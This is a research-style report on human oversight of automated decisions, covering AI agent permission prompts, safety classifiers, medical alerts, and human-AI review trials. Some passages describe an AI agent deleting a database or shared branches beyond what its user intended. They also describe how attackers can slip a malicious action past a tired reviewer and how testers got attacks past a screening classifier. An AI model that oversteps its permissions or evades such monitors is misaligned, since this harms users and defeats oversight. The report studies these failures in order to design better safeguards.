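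In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer's attention rather than testing human reviewers. A program scores 125 agent actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to the simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20 percent.

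In this model, asking for more approvals beyond a certain point makes the system less safe. If the program sends all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42 percent if it sends only the riskiest 64 percent of actions. Sending fewer than that lets more dangerous actions through again, because the program releases too many of them without review.

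An attacker could exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A cautious program that sends 88 percent of harmless actions for review would make the reviewer check 44 of them first. The reviewer would then have only a 60 percent chance of catching the malicious action. A program that sends 26 percent would make the reviewer check only 13, so the reviewer would still be fresh when the malicious action arrives.

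Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire. Anthropic's testers did catch less after many prompts, but they caught only about 17 percent even at the start, while the simulated reviewer starts at 100 percent. If real reviewers are closer to Anthropic's testers, fatigue explains only a small part of what they miss, and shorter sessions would not prevent the rest.

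### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask less often, and many users already arrange this themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with every permission check turned off. These rules are often too broad. A rule that allows any Python program permits almost any action, so auto mode ignores such rules and sends the commands to the classifier. Wang and colleagues also note that permissions tend to grow, because users keep clicking "always allow" and the products have no systematic way to shrink the list.

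A sandbox, which restricts the files and services that a command can reach, is a safer way to reduce prompts, because actions that can't do serious harm don't need approval. But sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as running a project's tests. Many harnesses then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, which brings back the prompts and encourages users to turn the sandbox off.

Asking people to approve whole plans replaces many small decisions with one that they are more likely to think about. It also lets them catch a wrong goal, which is hard to see in a single command. But a plan can leave out the dangerous detail. A user might approve "clean up old branches" thinking only of the copies on their own computer, and the agent might delete the shared ones too. The approval also does little to limit the agent unless software compares each later action with the plan. HEM requires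 such a check and holds the session if the agent's actions depart from its stated intent.

Previews address uninformative prompts by showing the user what an agent's actions do before the changes become final. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets the agent work on a provisional version of the user's files. The agent can inspect what each command changed and undo its mistakes. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. Some actions, such as reading a password, can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

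The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes remained provisional, so the user could still reject them, but only after noticing them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. This approach works well for files on the user's own computer. It would not hold back an email, a payment, or a command to a remote database, which would each need their own preview.

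Automatic screening saves the most human attention. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the screening classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent, or about 40, and the agent usually made one more attempt instead of interrupting anyone. A low false-positive rate matters greatly when dangerous actions are rare, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed, and Anthropic accepted more misses to achieve it. The classifier's quick first check alone missed 6.6 percent of the 52 risky actions and wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. Adding the slower second check cut wrong blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

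Wang and colleagues argue that screening by a model can't replace the user. They object first that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the classifier. Anthropic partly addresses this by withholding web pages and files from the classifier. Outside testers at Apollo Research still found attacks that got through. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7 percent of the testers' synthetic attacks, down from 12 percent.

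The second objection is harder to answer. Only the user knows what they meant, and a request such as "fix this bug" may not contain enough information for any model to judge what it permits. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent, which supports this objection. When the classifier can't tell whether the user agreed to something irreversible, it should still ask, and the user is more likely to read that prompt if they see few others.

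These remedies work best together, because each leaves a gap that another can fill. In a case like Lemkin's, the agent's login could let it read the live database but not change it. If the work required a deletion, the software could prepare the command, show that it would remove more than 1,200 records, and prompt the owner to grant access for that one change.

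## What trials and comparisons show about outcomes

Anthropic tested approval prompts by giving the same dangerous commands to people and to a classifier. Few studies of holds include even that comparison. To decide whether an action should wait for a person, a designer needs to know how the same cases turn out when the automation acts alone, when a person decides alone, and when a person reviews the automation's proposal.

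### What a fair test measures

A study can mislead if it doesn't compare people alone, automation alone, and the two together. If it doesn't test the automation alone, the automation may look useful as an aid even though people make its results worse. A study that doesn't test people alone can't show whether reviewers would have done better without seeing the automation's proposal.

The test also has to count the good actions that a reviewer refuses or delays. Suppose the automation is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *h* of its errors but also overturns a share *f* of its right answers. Review then changes the share of right outcomes by

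(1 − *a*)*h* − *af*.

Human review improves accuracy only if *h*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *h* is the chance that the reviewer overturns a wrong answer, *f* is the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one, and *a* is the share of answers the automation gets right. If the automation is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 99 percent, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely.

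Review can be worthwhile even with a less accurate reviewer when a bad action does more harm than a wrong refusal. Suppose 100 of 100,000 proposed actions are bad, and a reviewer stops half of the bad ones and 1 percent of the good ones. The reviewer then stops 50 bad actions and 999 good ones, so review is worthwhile if a bad action does more than about 20 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, provided the delay to the other actions is harmless.

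Delay is often harmful. A randomized trial at the University of Pennsylvania tested a hold on prescriptions that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can strengthen its effect and cause bleeding. Clinicians in one group had to call the pharmacy to continue with the order. Those in the other group saw an ordinary warning that they could easily override, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, an article on alerts in computerized ordering systems. Clinicians dropped the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57 percent) with the hold, and after 20 of 148 (14 percent) with the warning.

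The university's review board nevertheless stopped the trial after six months, because four patients in the hold group had received a drug they needed late. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. At the ordinary warning's success rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the hold stopped about 85 more. That is one known delay for every 21 additional orders stopped. Whether the hold was worth the delays depends on how many of the patients whose orders it stopped would otherwise have bled. The trial's main measure could not show this, because it recorded only whether the clinician reordered the drug within 10 minutes.

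### Overridden alerts and patient harm

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode 46 to 96 percent of medication alerts. Expert reviewers judged 29 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

An override rate alone is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 alerts, of which 70 are justified, and clinicians at both override 930, a rate of 93 percent. Clinicians at the first hospital heed exactly the 70 justified alerts. Clinicians at the second choose which 70 to heed at random, so they override about 65 of the justified alerts and patients get almost no protection.

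*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3 percent) were clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists some innocent reasons for an override, such as a duplicate message or a known exception.

A better measure links each override to what happened to the patient. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed did this, and all five found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. One followed patients in six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, where clinicians overrode 88.5 percent of alerts. Independent reviewers examined 2,448 of the overrides and judged 82 percent appropriate. When the patient received the drug, a definite or possible adverse event followed 16.5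 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Adjusting for age, sex and organ failure barely changed this gap.

Based on these figures, about 13 of the 56 adverse events followed inappropriate overrides. The rest followed overrides that the reviewers considered reasonable, because those overrides were much more common. Better judgment about alerts would therefore have prevented at most a minority of the events. Nearly all the events were only possibly due to the drug, and many were abnormal heart readings rather than injuries a patient would notice.

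The same clinicians dismissed 97 percent of alerts about kidney function, many of which were clinically insignificant, but only 2 percent of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. This suggests that they distinguished useful alerts from useless ones, at least by type.

Serious harm from overrides appears uncommon, which makes it hard to study. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarizes an earlier study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts, in which researchers identified seven adverse drug events. These events were more likely when the override was a mistake.

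Counts of rescues are also a poor guide, as the figures for automatic ground-collision avoidance showed. In a hospital, a patient who gets worse because an order waited too long may never be counted.

### People reviewing an AI's decisions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured all three and were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of this evidence concerns something close to a hold by consent.

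To combine results on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74 percent of people without it. But people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

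Relative skill explained much of the variation. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

In one set of experiments, the AI was equally accurate at identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. In a separate medical study, *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds with and without an AI's advice. Half the scans showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve.

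| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds (accuracy) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Finding severe valve narrowing (share of cases found) | 79.4% | 100% | 83.8% |

Accuracy on the bird task rose by 17 percentage points out of a possible 27, so people must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors. On the hotel review task, they overturned more right answers than wrong ones.

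The cardiologists rejected the AI's correct advice in many of the cases they would have missed without it. Their improvement from 79.4 to 83.8 percent was not statistically significant. Most of the cases they missed had a low pressure difference across the valve, which makes them harder to recognize. Even with the AI's help, they found only 72 percent of such cases. The AI cut their average reading time from 6.0 to 4.5 minutes.

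The AI's perfect score may partly reflect the study's design, because the AI works from the ultrasound measurements and guideline criteria, and the study defined severe cases by some of the same measurements. The AI also flagged 18 of the 50 scans with moderate narrowing, although those patients had signs of heart damage. At least one author is affiliated with Echo IQ, an AI company.

The pooled results also have limits. The "better of the two" is a demanding standard because researchers identify it after seeing the scores, while an organization may not know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. About 85 percent of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. The experiments' tasks and procedures may also have differed from those in real workplaces.

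Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because more than 90 percent had no measurement of the AI alone. Most research on working with AI therefore can't show whether involving a person improved on the AI alone.

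Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is an association, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. AI agents did nearly all of the review, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to cover older models because they take time to publish. If AI is now better at a given task than the version tested, the earlier results on relative skill suggest that giving a reviewer the final say could reduce accuracy more than these averages indicate.

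### More automation and recovery from failure

A reviewer may also have to take over when the automation fails. Engineering psychologists have studied how the amount of automation affects people's ability to do this. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the conclusion of their 2014 meta-analysis that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works but makes people perform worse when it fails. They compare this to a tall tree, which falls harder than a short one.

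The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments. Too few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (+0.51, from 16 experiments) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.34, from nine). It was also associated with lower workload and less awareness of what the system was doing.

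The trade-off looked much steeper when the automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This matters for holds by consent, which lie beyond that boundary. But the −0.90 is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments, including the space-capsule experiment described earlier, measured performance after a breakdown.

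Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports an experiment with licensed nuclear crews in a full control-room simulator. The crews carried out procedures on a computerized system with varying degrees of automation. With more automation, they performed no worse when something failed, and their awareness of the situation improved.

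Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because a valve in the plant failed while the support system kept working, so more support might well have helped. They also object that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, did not measure routine performance, and tested whether operators knew which readings were important instead of what the readings were. The operators reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased. The first objection seems decisive, so the nuclear experiment leaves open what happens when automation itself breaks down.

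*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment on automation failure, in which 204 students managed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the other half, it highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether they would come too close and then act. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the highlighting version resolved the missed conflicts faster, which supports the trade-off, though the participants were again students.

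Other experiments compare forms of final approval more directly, with mixed implications:

- *Release kept by the pilot.* In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets in a flight simulation. Pilots who kept the final decision to release the weapon responded faster on monitoring than pilots whose system was fully automated. Faster monitoring suggests that the pilots stayed more engaged, but it doesn't measure how many wrong releases they would have stopped.
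- *Consent and veto.* *Teammates Instead of Tools* reports that people identified fewer targets correctly when working manually than when the automation needed their consent or gave them a veto.
- *High automation in a complex control task.* Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, found that the highest level of automation gave the most consistent performance and that workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions.

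### Doctors and a failing AI

A reviewer may also have to notice when an AI keeps running but has begun to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students in Germany. Each participant listened to 40 heart recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests.

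The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right in 90 percent of cases in the first block, then 60, 50 and finally 0 percent. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half had to classify each recording themselves first, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. Researchers call this method cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they see the advice.

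Participants were right 81 percent of the time in the first block, compared with 90 percent for the AI, so they must have overturned at least 9.5 percent of its right answers. In the last block, every answer from the AI was wrong. Participants' accuracy fell to 58 percent, so they must have accepted the AI's answer in the other 42 percent of cases.

This experiment could measure automation bias because half the participants gave their own answers before seeing the AI's. Their unassisted accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so the recordings had not become harder. Their final answers got worse because they changed correct answers after seeing the AI's. In the last three blocks, people with the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than people without it.

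Judging first did not protect them. In the last block, the group that did so was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The 12.5-point gap is less than twice its standard error of about 7 points, so it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does count against the idea that an independent first answer is enough. If the same person can revise that answer in private, it may no longer be independent by the time anyone else can use it. A system could instead record both answers and send disagreements to a third person.

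Participants lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

The experiment has important limits. It tested only a rapid decline in reliability. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign of a malfunction, so its results may partly reflect confusion about the mismatch. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. But they could replay each recording as often as they wanted, and the interruptions and time pressure on real wards would probably make oversight harder.

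Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight: a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. Participants working with the AI did no better than the AI alone in the first block, when the AI was good, and did worse than a person alone in the later blocks, when it was bad.

### One radiologist or two

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI system to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and a second read only those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

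Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The table also includes counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

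| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported system found 29 percent more cancers, and radiologists did 44 percent less reading. ecancer reports a 12 percent fall in interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the reduction is uncertain. The trial aimed to show that the new system was no more than 20 percent worse, and it did.

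Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, which raised the share found at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would probably have appeared later, and treating those early may help, but others might never have caused illness. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's experts think most of the benefit is genuine, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from the next screening rounds should help settle this.

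A rough calculation shows why this trigger used the second radiologist's time efficiently. If reading work fell by 44 percent, about 12 percent of mammograms had a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study of the same software, reports that 87 percent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the Swedish figures were similar, about one in 22 mammograms in the two-reader group contained a cancer that screening could find, compared with about one in 1,100 in the single-reader group.

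However, only 45 percent of interval cancers in the Norwegian study had a score of 10. A trigger like this can't direct extra attention to a cancer the AI misses.

MASAI tested the assignment of a second reader and the marks on the images together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the benefit. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, recommends continuous monitoring wherever such systems are used.

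### What separates the successes from the failures

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate each cause, but several differences recur.

In MASAI, the AI allocated human effort rather than giving people a finished answer to approve. The cardiologists and the participants in the heart-sound experiment mostly had to decide whether to accept the AI's conclusion. When the AI was better than they were, each disagreement was more likely to be their mistake. Organizations can check for this before they install a hold by comparing how the reviewers and the automation perform on the same cases.

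A reviewer also needs evidence that the automation lacks. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had only the recording and a short description of the patient, whereas a doctor on a ward could also consider the patient's symptoms and other tests. Automation can also catch cases that independent reviewers miss. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result, so it could not influence their judgments. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. Reviewers can still miss evidence that is available to them, as Olson and Sarter's pilots did when they overlooked conflicts that their displays could have revealed.

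Very rare errors are harder to catch. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice a problem and step in effectively as automation becomes more reliable. The heart-sound AI was wrong in at least one case out of ten, so its reviewers had far more practice at finding errors than supervisors of a system that fails once in 10,000 cases. A trigger that concentrates likely errors, as MASAI's score concentrated cancers, can make a reviewer's task more like that of the heart-sound reviewers.

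Reviewers need enough time to check an action, and the patient or process has to be able to wait while they do. Griffiths and colleagues found that their students resolved fewer missed conflicts when they felt busier or more tired than usual. But extra time doesn't correct misplaced trust, which the heart-sound participants showed even though they could take as long as they liked. In the Pennsylvania trial, clinicians could call a pharmacist, but the delay itself became the problem.

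Reviewers also need to learn whether they were right. In the heart-sound experiment, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating for each case but were not told the correct diagnosis. A hospital that later confirms its diagnoses could have detected the malfunction statistically. An AI that is 96 percent accurate would get four or more cases wrong in fewer than one in 2,000 ten-case blocks, so the second block alone would have been strong evidence of a fault. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers, who can track results over many patients, may be better able to detect such faults than a doctor treating one patient at a time.

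### Accountability and rare cases

Some people would keep a human reviewer even where trials find that the automation does better alone, partly for accountability. A patient may want a doctor who can explain a decision and answer for it, and the law may require one. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that improving on human performance can be the right goal where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

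This is a good reason to make someone responsible, but not necessarily to make them approve every action. A doctor who signs off on an AI's findings without being able to detect its errors takes the blame without preventing the harm. Schlicker and colleagues suggest sharing accountability with the hospital that installs a system and the company that develops it. Those organizations choose the system and can monitor or withdraw it. A named manager who has to stop a system when its error rate rises may provide more accountability than thousands of routine approvals.

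The second reason is that trials rarely include the unusual cases in which human judgment might matter most. Even MASAI, with about 106,000 women, was too small to determine whether the 12 percent fall in interval cancers was real. A trial with a good chance of detecting a difference of that size would need nearly 600,000 women in each group. A trial could also miss a failure that affects one case in a million, even if that failure is disastrous.

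Researchers can test for some rare failures by creating them, as the heart-sound experiment did. Its last block offers some support for keeping a person involved, because the AI alone would have been right in none of the cases and people raised accuracy to 58 percent. But in the first block, people reduced accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points. If both figures applied elsewhere and every error did equal harm, routine review would reduce overall harm only if the AI failed this completely in more than about 13 percent of cases, which is far too often for a rare malfunction. If an error during a malfunction did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to about 0.15 percent.

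The calculation assumes that nobody would otherwise notice the malfunction. Monitoring that stopped a failing system after a few dozen cases would leave fewer errors for reviewers to catch. Monitoring would help less with a single unusual case, such as a patient with a condition absent from the AI's training data, because it would not produce a series of errors. A reviewer might recognize such a case, but to measure how often, a study would have to deliberately include such cases among ordinary ones.
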